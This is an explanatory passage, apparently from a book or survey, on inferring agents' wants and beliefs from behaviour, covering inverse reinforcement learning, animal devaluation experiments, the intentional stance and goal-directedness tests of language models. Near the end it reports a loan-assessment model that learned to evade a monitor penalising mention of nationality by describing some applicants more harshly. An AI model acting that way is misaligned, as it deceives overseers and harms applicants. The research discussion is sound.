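Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about an agent's rewards that further experiments can remove from ambiguity that will always remain. The second kind, which they call *representational* unidentifiability, covers rescaling and constant rewards. Rescaling is harmless, like counting in cents instead of dollars. Constant rewards are more troublesome, because an agent that doesn't care what happens might do anything, including what we observed. Amin and Singh set that possibility aside.

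*Experimental* unidentifiability arises because we haven't yet seen the agent in the right environment. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square called x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't make the journey longer. We can find out whether it likes y at all by moving the walls, and how much by making x harder to reach and seeing when the agent settles for y.

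If we could build any environment we liked, we could recover the whole reward function except for its scale. Amin and Singh's procedure first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering states in pairs. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The first gamble has even chances. If the agent turns it down, the next has a better chance of the best state, and so on. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so after ten rounds the range is about a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. Ramsey would have measured the value of a machine coffee in the same way, but Amin and Singh's procedure can do it for all the states at once.

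In practice we can rarely change an environment so freely, but observing the agent in only one environment can be very misleading. Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, where the best square was worth 10. Even their best estimate from a single maze typically got the value of at least one square wrong by more than 5.

They avoid potential shaping by assuming that reward depends only on the agent's state. If it can also depend on the move, rebuilding the rooms won't help, but changing the agent's patience might. If the cat's γ were 0.9, it would still go to the kitchen with the old rewards, but with the new ones it should stay in the hall, because staying is worth 0 and going to the kitchen for good is worth 3 − 9 = −6. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that behaviour under two discount factors can help to identify the reward of agents whose choices include a certain kind of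 noise. We can't easily make a cat more patient, but we can make its future count for less by ending the session at random.

### Agents that may be irrational

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts to maximise its reward, but people often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes any biases the agent has. We observe only the policy and have to infer both the planner and the reward function from it.

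They suppose that we already know the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations it has never faced, so watching it for longer can't help. Even then, very different pairs fit. Here are four for the cat:

| Planner | Reward function | How we would describe the cat |
|---|---|---|
| does what is best for its reward | 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall | it likes the kitchen |
| does what is worst for its reward | −1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall | it hates the kitchen and always gets things wrong |
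| goes to the kitchen and stays, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | it wants nothing and acts from habit |
| does whatever pays most this minute | 1 for whatever it in fact does, 0 otherwise | it wants to do exactly what it does |

The cat that acts from habit could have any other reward function, because its planner ignores the reward. The policy alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

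Rubinstein and Salant had already described a human version of the cat that always gets things wrong. They imagine a man whose happiness we could measure and who consistently acts to minimise it, perhaps because of a fault in his "operating system" or a bad rule of thumb. His choices pass every test of consistency, but the ranking we infer from them is the reverse of his real one. Rubinstein had published the example in 2006, and he and Salant used it to warn economists against treating choices as a measure of well-being.

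The mistake could do harm if a machine acts on what it infers. Suppose an assistant has to open one of two doors for someone and has no idea which one he wants open. If it just picks one, it may cause the largest possible loss. Its best option is to toss a coin, which makes its expected loss half of that. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem of this kind to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss would be at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

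Scientists generally prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, but this preference does not exclude the strange pairs, contrived as they are. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits also gives us the policy, since we can run the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The habit pair is just the policy with an instruction to ignore the reward, so it is among the simplest pairs. The pair that does the worst for its reward needs a program hardly longer than the sensible pair's, because we only have to add a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward.

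Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible description of a human is much more complicated than the habit. It would have to specify every bias in detail, including why an arbitrary number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this only as a conjecture, and it may be false. If the shortest way to predict a chess program's moves is to say that it searches for positions that lead to a win, then the habit has to contain the whole search, and the sensible description may be just as short.

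Even so, a tie would give us no reason to prefer the sensible pair. A small difference in length could matter, because the usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the perverse pair is about a thousand times less likely. But engineers often write planners that minimise a number, which they call a cost. The program would be the same if we called the number a reward and the planner perverse, so we can't use its length to decide which description is right.

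Looking inside the agent might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player whose hand can lose only if her opponent holds the last two tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she is behind. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. If we could read the program she was running, we could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from his behaviour, but only if we knew what its parts represented.

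### Adding assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward function requires what they call *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People agree quite well about what others want, so they must share many of these assumptions. Programs need them too, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) makes the same point about inverse reinforcement learning in general.

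Many programs assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, and slip less often when more is at stake. For a choice between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. This assumption excludes the habit and the perverse planner from the start. But many human errors aren't random. Suppose someone wishes she could give up smoking, but lights a cigarette on nine occasions out of ten. With the noise set at its standard level, the program will infer that smoking is better for her than not smoking by ln 9, or about 2.2. Another year of data showing the same pattern would make this estimate more certain.

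A more flexible approach is to learn the person's biases from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" (2019), using a neural network as the planner. Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the network was only an approximate planner, which reduced accuracy more than learning the biases improved it.

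Learning the biases still requires assumptions. We could learn the planner from tasks where we already know the reward, but somebody has to tell us that reward. Or we could start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it until it fits, which assumes that people are nearly rational. These assumptions seem reasonable for most people in most situations, but they would fail for Rubinstein and Salant's unhappy man.

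In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman specify an agent's likely mistakes in advance. Their agents may have false beliefs and may give too much weight to the rewards they can get soonest. In *hyperbolic discounting*, a standard version of this bias, a reward *d* steps away is worth its full value divided by 1 + *d*.

Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 24, and divides each value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. The shortest route to the café is five steps long and passes a doughnut shop after three. At the start, the meal is worth 24 ÷ 6 = 4 and the doughnut 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth 24 ÷ 3 = 8, so she goes in and has the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call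 an agent *naive* if she doesn't foresee this change and *sophisticated* if she does. A sophisticated agent may take a longer route that avoids the shop. If that route takes seven steps, the meal is worth 24 ÷ 8 = 3 at the start, which is still more than the doughnut.

The program calculates how probable many combinations of wants, beliefs, biases and noise are, given the agent's route. If the agent heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut, the program infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive and likes the café more than the doughnut shop, but not by too much. If she takes the long way to the café, past a closed noodle shop, she may also have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed.

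Evans and colleagues compared the program with people in three experiments:

- They told 120 people that the agent knew which places were open, and showed them evidence that she liked the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations on which she had given in to temptation or avoided it.
- They asked another 71 people to explain one of the two routes without this information. People now often mentioned false beliefs or a preference for one doughnut shop over another, and the program gave high scores to the same kinds of explanation.
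- They showed 50 people an agent who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought so too.

Evans and colleagues describe that 54% as a majority, with a margin of error of seven percentage points. But for 50 people a 95% margin would be about fourteen points, so opinion may well have been evenly divided. The result is still a problem for a program that assumes only noise. Since the agent chose doughnuts more often, the program would infer that she preferred them.

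The agent in these experiments was a figure on a grid, so there was no fact about what she preferred. The program's agreement with people shows that it makes roughly the same assumptions they do, which is useful if we want machines to understand people as people understand one another. It doesn't show that the assumptions are true. We can test some of them. If we tell a real woman that the noodle shop is closed and she still takes the long way round, she wasn't going there for noodles. But no test could refute the hypothesis that she hates the café and always chooses what she least wants, because it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the sensible hypothesis. We reject it because it is absurd, which is the reason Köszegi and Rabin gave in the case of cake and death.

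### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

We often want to know an agent's goal so that we can predict what it will do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well we could make such predictions if we already knew the goal. They assume that the agent always does what it expects will best serve its goal, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that it has accurate beliefs about what its decisions would lead to in the environment where we observed it. Grounding is plausible for an AI system that learned in that environment by trial and error. We would still be uncertain about what the agent believes would happen elsewhere.

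In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. It learned from patients with different blood pressures. We now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that brings everyone's blood pressure to one particular level. The AI knows that 40 out of every 100 patients in training already had that level, and that A cured all 40 while B would have cured 20. But it never saw how the other 60 would do if a drug changed their blood pressure, so it could believe anything about how they would respond.

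| What the AI may believe about the other 60 | Recover with A | Recover with B | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would cure them all and A none | 40 | 80 | −0.4 |
| A would cure them all and B none | 100 | 20 | +0.8 |

Bellot and colleagues call the advantage the AI sees in one decision over another its *preference gap*. The gap could be as low as −0.4 for A over B and as low as −0.8 for B over A. Because both figures are negative, we can't rule out either treatment, even though A cured more of the 40 patients we can be sure about.

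The paper's first theorem generalises this. Suppose the new situation fixes some feature of the environment at a value that sometimes occurred in training. We can be sure the agent will reject a decision if and only if some alternative would still look better when, in all the cases that training leaves open, we assume the worst about the alternative and the best about the decision. If 80 of the 100 patients had already had the right blood pressure, and A had cured all 80 of them while B had cured 40, then A would cure at least 80 of the 100 and B at most 60, so we could be sure that the AI would not choose B.

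Weaker assumptions give wider limits. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment may be slightly wrong, the lowest possible gaps fall to about −0.55 and −0.88 in one calculation. The AI may also have learned a slightly different goal from the one we measured. If it counts as successes at least 90% of the recoveries that we do, the lowest possible gaps are −0.64 and −0.82. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to ours, both fall to −1 and we can't infer anything from its behaviour about which treatment it would choose. Seeing it in more environments can narrow the limits again. But we can't learn from any amount of behaviour whether the AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done just as well if she had belonged to another group.

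These limits allow for every set of beliefs that fits, however odd. A doctor who had seen A cure 40 patients out of 40 would hardly expect it to fail in all of the other 60, and under Lewis's principle of charity we could assume that she didn't. We have less reason to assume this about an AI system, which may have learned from the data in a way no doctor would.

### A test with known answers

We can seldom check an inference about what a person wants against the truth. Starace and Soule, in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, tried to avoid this problem by assigning goals to agents. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, play characters exploring a grid. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine "belief systems" from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which classifies characters as good, neutral or evil, and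 as lawful, neutral or chaotic. There were 36 combinations in all. Starace and Soule then trained other programs to identify a character's motivation and belief system from a record of its encounters and actions. After removing unsuitable games, they had 10,338 left, with about 1.2 million steps in total.

The programs identified the motivation 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The best program identified the belief system only 34% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 23% for lawful neutral characters to 59% for chaotic evil ones.

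These results don't show that wants are easy to infer and beliefs are hard. A "belief system" here is a moral outlook, which concerns what a character wants at least as much as what it thinks the world is like. The motivations were also unusually easy to see in behaviour, because a character whose goal is speed takes as few actions as it can, and one whose goal is exploration visits as many places as it can. Helping a stranger, by contrast, may come from kindness or from hope of a favour in return. The programs also had only four motivations to choose from, and didn't have to allow for a character that wanted something else or pursued its goal badly.

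The low figure for moral outlooks is also hard to interpret, because answers were scored against the outlook in the model's instructions, which the model may not have followed. In one game, a character instructed to be chaotic evil was offered power over helpless prisoners but reported the abuse to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect that the model's safety training often caused such behaviour. If a character acts well despite its instructions, a program that doesn't classify it as evil hasn't misread its behaviour.

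Starace and Soule leave open whether a better program could identify the outlook more than 34% of the time. An older kind of network had managed only 24%, so part of the difficulty lay in the programs that did the inferring. Starace and Soule also tested their programs on characters played by language models other than Llama. A blind judge found that these characters kept to their profiles about as well as Llama's did, but the programs identified them less accurately, which suggests that the programs had partly learned how Llama plays a character.

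## How can one test whether a system acts on wants and beliefs at all?

Starace and Soule's programs had to assign every character one of four motivations, so they would have assigned one even to a marble rolling across the grid. Most methods for inferring a goal share this weakness, because they assume there is a goal.

Animal psychologists have long worried about this assumption. A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to want food and to believe that pressing will bring it. But food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement by itself. The press would then be a *habit*, a response to a cue that doesn't depend on what the response will bring. An action is *goal-directed* if the animal chooses it for the outcome it expects. Habitual and goal-directed presses look the same as long as pressing still brings food and the rat still likes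 it.

### Making the food worthless

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published experiments that could tell a habit from a goal-directed action. Their method, *outcome devaluation*, has three stages:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. They also get a second kind free, whatever they do.
2. With no lever present, the experimenters pair one kind of pellet with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats fall ill after the pellets they worked for, and the others after the free ones.
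3. The lever returns, and the experimenters count presses, but no food comes.

The rats pressed the lever less if they had fallen ill after eating the kind of pellet it delivered. All the rats had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No rat had ever pressed the lever and got food it disliked. The obvious explanation is that the rats combined two things they had learned separately: pressing brings these pellets, and these pellets are now disgusting.

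The test has to leave out the food because otherwise a rat could learn from each new pellet to stop pressing, even if it had been pressing from habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as often as other rats while no food came. When pressing brought food again, one group of them pressed clearly less than its controls. The rats with the aversion had also visited the food tray less often during the test without food, so they did dislike the food. Evidently, the same rat can press a lever from habit and still decide whether to check the tray by how much it values the food.

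Long training can produce such habits. In 1982, Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, while rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, many later studies replicated the effect. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 training sessions still pressed less after devaluation. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and her colleagues described five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long practice.

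Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal fill up on it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice drank one flavour of a liquid food for 45 minutes and then had access to the lever. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they used to work for than after filling up on another. Each mouse took the test both ways, so the experimenters could compare it with itself.

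### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed two conditions that an action must meet before we explain it by a belief and a want:

- *The belief criterion*: the action depends on what it causes, so the animal stops if the action no longer brings the outcome.
- *The desire criterion*: the action depends on how much the outcome is now worth to the animal.

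Devaluation tests the desire criterion. To test the belief criterion, we have to change what the action does. In a 1980 experiment by Lynn Hammond, a rat had a 0.05 chance of a reward in each second in which it pressed a lever, and no chance otherwise. Hammond then gave the same chance of a reward in seconds without a press. A press was as likely as before to be followed by a reward, but pressing no longer made a reward more likely, and the rats pressed much less.

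Heyes and Dickinson argued that even running towards food can fail the belief criterion. Wayne Hershberger had put chicks in a runway where the food bowl moved away twice as fast as they approached it, and came closer if they backed away. The chicks kept running after the bowl. If they had been running because they believed it would get them food, they should have learned to back away.

This conclusion is open to doubt, because the chicks may have had a belief they couldn't give up. Everywhere else a chick has been, walking towards something has brought it nearer. A person in a house of mirrors may also keep reaching the wrong way. In 1995, Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disputed Heyes and Dickinson's reading of such experiments and defended observations of animals in the wild as evidence about what the animals believe and want.

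An animal can also fail the desire criterion without acting from habit. In 1991, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of food with illness, rats kept pressing a lever for the food unless they had tasted it again before the test. A rat apparently has to find out that it no longer likes the food, and until then it may press because it still wants it.

An animal may also pass the test without any belief about what its action will do. Perhaps the lever reminded Adams and Dickinson's rats of the pellets, and the reminder put them off. To address this possibility, Dickinson and other colleagues later trained rats to push a single pole one way for one food and the other way for another. After the rats came to dislike one of the foods, they pushed less in the direction that had earned it. The pole would remind them of both foods equally, so they must have learned which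 food each push brought.

Yet a very short program could meet both criteria. Suppose it stores the chance that a press brings food, which it estimates by counting, and the value of the food. It presses whenever the chance times the value is more than 0.01. With a chance of 0.05 and a value of 1, it presses. If we set either number to zero, it stops. Either the program has a belief and a want, or having them takes more than meeting the two criteria.

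### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to credit very simple systems with beliefs and wants. In "True Believers" (1981), he described the *intentional stance*, a strategy for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, as Lewis's principle of charity also recommends, and predict that it will act accordingly. Taking the *physical stance* instead means predicting its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and wants if we can predict its behaviour reliably and well from the intentional stance, and that having them involves nothing more.

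One objection is that thermostats would then have beliefs, since we can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder than that. Dennett accepted this, but not every object qualifies. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there predicts only that it will stay put, which we already knew. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains that if we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws do easily. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees".

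Dennett added that a simple thermostat's beliefs are hardly about anything in particular. The same switch could control the level of a tank if it were connected to a different machine. If we give the thermostat eyes, a way to order fuel and a memory of which rooms people use, fewer interpretations fit what it does. He thought there was no exact point in this process where it would start to have real beliefs.

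The rival view is that beliefs and wants are internal states that produce behaviour. Jerry Fodor thought that to believe something is to have a sentence-like representation of it in the head that plays the right part in reasoning. Ned Block's 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" gives the best example in support of this view. Block imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and just looks up the right one. We could predict the machine very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but few of us would say that it thinks.

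Nobody could build such a table. Even with only 20 sensible ways to continue at each of 100 points, it would need about 10¹³⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So in practice, anything that talks sensibly for long must be working out its replies somehow. Good prediction is therefore strong evidence of the right internal organisation, but Block can still say that the organisation is what matters.

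Treating a system as having a preference can also predict its behaviour when no internal state represents that preference. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. Its opponent can prepare for this by treating it as a preference, but the program doesn't have to represent that kind of attack, since it may find each one through a new search of the possible moves. Smith and his colleagues side with Dennett and think that an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary.

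### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They watch an object move around a grid that has walls and four coloured balloons, and compare two hypotheses. If it is a *device*, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. If it is an *agent*, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from occasional errors. Each hypothesis gives the observed path some probability. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule says that

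P(agent) = P(path if agent) ÷ (P(path if agent) + P(path if device)).

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better fit. A difference of 1 makes the better hypothesis about 2.7 times as likely.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
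| reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

On the straight path, the agent hypothesis is about 940 times as likely as the device hypothesis. It is also much more likely on the roundabout path, because an object with no goal would be unlikely to reach that balloon at all. The random mover has a 92% chance of being a device, but only because the comparison allows just these two hypotheses, and neither describes it well.

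The answer depends on what we allow agents and devices to be. One object headed for the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. It scored 64.5 as a device, 92.1 as an agent that could never change its goal, and 30.3 as an agent that could. If we instead allowed a device to be any computer program, some devices would contain a complete planner, and describing an agent as a device would make the description longer only by the length of that planner. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with simplicity.

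### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water, but the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

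In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it goes left, with a probability of 0.3. We can now change the set-up in either of two ways. We can put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time. If it wants cheese and knows about the change, it should now go left in both cases. Changing the ice tests something like the belief criterion, and Hershberger's chicks would fail it.

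The mouse has to know about the change, or have enough trials to discover it. Otherwise, if it keeps going right, we can't tell whether it has no goal or just hasn't noticed the change. We had the same difficulty with Tony, who thought the pizzeria was closed.

By this standard a thermostat isn't an agent. If we swapped the heater for a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by trial and error. Once training ends, the program follows a fixed policy, and only the program together with its training would adapt. This seems the right way to explain where a simple system's apparent goals come from, but it makes whether something counts as an agent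 depend on where we draw the system's boundary. A language model's weights are usually fixed after training too, yet it may still change its behaviour when we tell it in a prompt that an action now has a different effect.

### How goal-directed is it?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score. The score measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by assuming it acts at random.

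Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1. We assume that a mouse that wanted cheese would be noisily rational, with an adjustable number β for how competent it is:

P(towards the cheese) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β).

If β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it makes fewer mistakes. The best fit is β = ln 2, which gives 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. We then take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gives to what the mouse does, and subtract the same figure for a coin toss:

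0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the formula allows β to be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could put a minus sign on that mouse's score. But a mouse that hates cheese would still get the same score as one that wants cheese but always gets things wrong.

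The score measures evidence of a goal, so it is lower when the goal is easy to reach by accident. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the scores of perfectly competent programs fell. The score also depends on which outcomes we consider as possible goals. If a system's own actions count as its goal, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little.

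*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that no such measure can be objective. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. If there is cheese, we can still ask whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or just to have it. If two mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing.

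We can answer some of these questions by experiment, for instance by putting cheese back in the maze or swapping one piece for another. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we have to choose which differences to test, and no list of tests will cover them all. So the mouse's score of 0.19 is a fact about the mouse only once we have specified the outcomes and kinds of goal we are considering.

### Do language models try?

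A system may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities on small tasks and then seeing whether it uses them in a larger one. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

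In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with a random error each time. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, and that the model should average 18 cm given how accurately it estimates the height of a single block. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model that measures badly could still score 1 by doing as well as its measurements allow.

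Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before building its towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to reflect something fairly general about them. All eight models are now old, and newer ones may score differently.

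A low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that its training may have taught it to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and that these aims compete with building a tall tower. A high score also doesn't show that the model has wants in any richer sense than a chess program does.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both a model's behaviour and its internal workings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned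 from texts about games that keys are worth having.

They then trained a small network to read the layout of the grid from the model's internal activity. This network identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within a square or two of its real position. On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been good moves if the layout read by the network had been the real one. We explain people's mistakes in the same way when we say that someone crossed the road to a closed café because they believed it was open. But some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance, especially on open grids, where two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. The share of mistakes that fit was highest on fairly open grids and lowest in mazes.

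It is also unclear whether the model uses this map. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Changing a single layer at the positions they had read the map from made no difference. The model's moves changed only when they altered every layer at once at certain other positions in the text. Davidson's point that someone can have a reason without acting on it applies here too, since a network may be able to read a belief in the model that plays no part in what the model does.

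One could also repeat Adams and Dickinson's experiment on a language model. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes training an agent to earn an outcome, then either setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without announcing the change, or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The proposal doesn't rely on behaviour alone, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. A language model might stop performing the trained action just because it takes "worthless" as a hint to stop. We could check for this by giving it two actions that earn different outcomes and telling it, without mentioning either action, that one outcome is worthless.

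### When both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain

Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually take an animal's wants for granted, since most animals want food, safety and mates. If a hungry dog ignores a closed box with meat in it, we conclude that it doesn't know about the meat. With a language model, we know neither what it wants nor what it believes, so we can infer much less about either from what it does. The same problem arises with the woman who crossed the street, though in her case we know roughly how much people like coffee.

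A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make the model say otherwise. When they instead gave it roles from a test of honesty, such as a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president, and then told it that it could stop role-playing, it almost always said it was Gemini. We might say Gemini really believed it was Qwen but was only playing the agent. If so, its false statement to the president was closer to acting than to lying.

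Even when we know how a model was trained, we may not know why it acts as it does. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of using harsher words for them, much like the rat's habit. To find out, we would have to change what the model thinks the monitor will notice and see whether its language changes.

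Language models are easier to test than rats in one respect, because we can put a model in thousands of slightly different situations and start it afresh each time. Smith and colleagues recommend comparing a model's behaviour across such situations, but warn that each new prompt may change the model's beliefs as well as test them.

In "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an *interpretationist* view, like Dennett and Lewis, on which a system has whatever beliefs and wants make the best sense of its behaviour. On this view, we have to work out a language model's beliefs and wants together, just as we would for Lewis's Karl, by considering everything the model does in all its conversations. But this reply depends on how well we can tell which interpretation is best. If a model behaves like an honest assistant in one conversation and a scheming spy in the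 next, we could interpret it as one agent that wants to play whatever part it is given, or as two characters with different wants.

In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), David Chalmers calls for methods that describe an AI system's internal workings in terms of what it believes, wants and considers likely. He sets researchers the goal of *thought logging*, a running record of these attitudes. In another paper from 2025, he suggests speaking of *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires. We can then study them without first settling whether they are real beliefs and desires.

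A record of this kind would have to distinguish wants from beliefs, and the map that Arghal and colleagues found does not. It shows roughly where the model takes the goal to be, but a model that didn't want to reach the goal might have the same map. Devaluation could help. If we told the model that the goal square was now worthless, and the model went elsewhere while its map still showed the goal in the same place, we would have some evidence that a separate state had been leading it to the goal.

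## Do language models' choices reveal a stable ordering?

Chalmers's quasi-desires help us predict what a language model does only if they stay much the same from one prompt to the next. We can check this by testing whether the model's choices fit a single ranking of the options. Researchers can put the same pair of options to a model hundreds of times, because it can answer each time with no memory of its earlier answers.

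### From many choices to one scale

Most studies follow a procedure from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Researchers describe two states of the world, labelled A and B, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. One state might be that the model receives a pet parrot, and another that AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The researchers then swap the two descriptions, ask again, and pool the answers to estimate how likely the model is to pick one state over the other.

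They used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair would be expensive, so they let the answers so far decide which pairs to ask about next. To the results they fitted a *Thurstonian model*, a random utility model like Bradley–Terry but with normally distributed noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

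where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose x has an average utility one unit higher than y. If both variances are 1/2, the model picks x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If both are 8, it picks x with probability Φ(1/4), or 60%.

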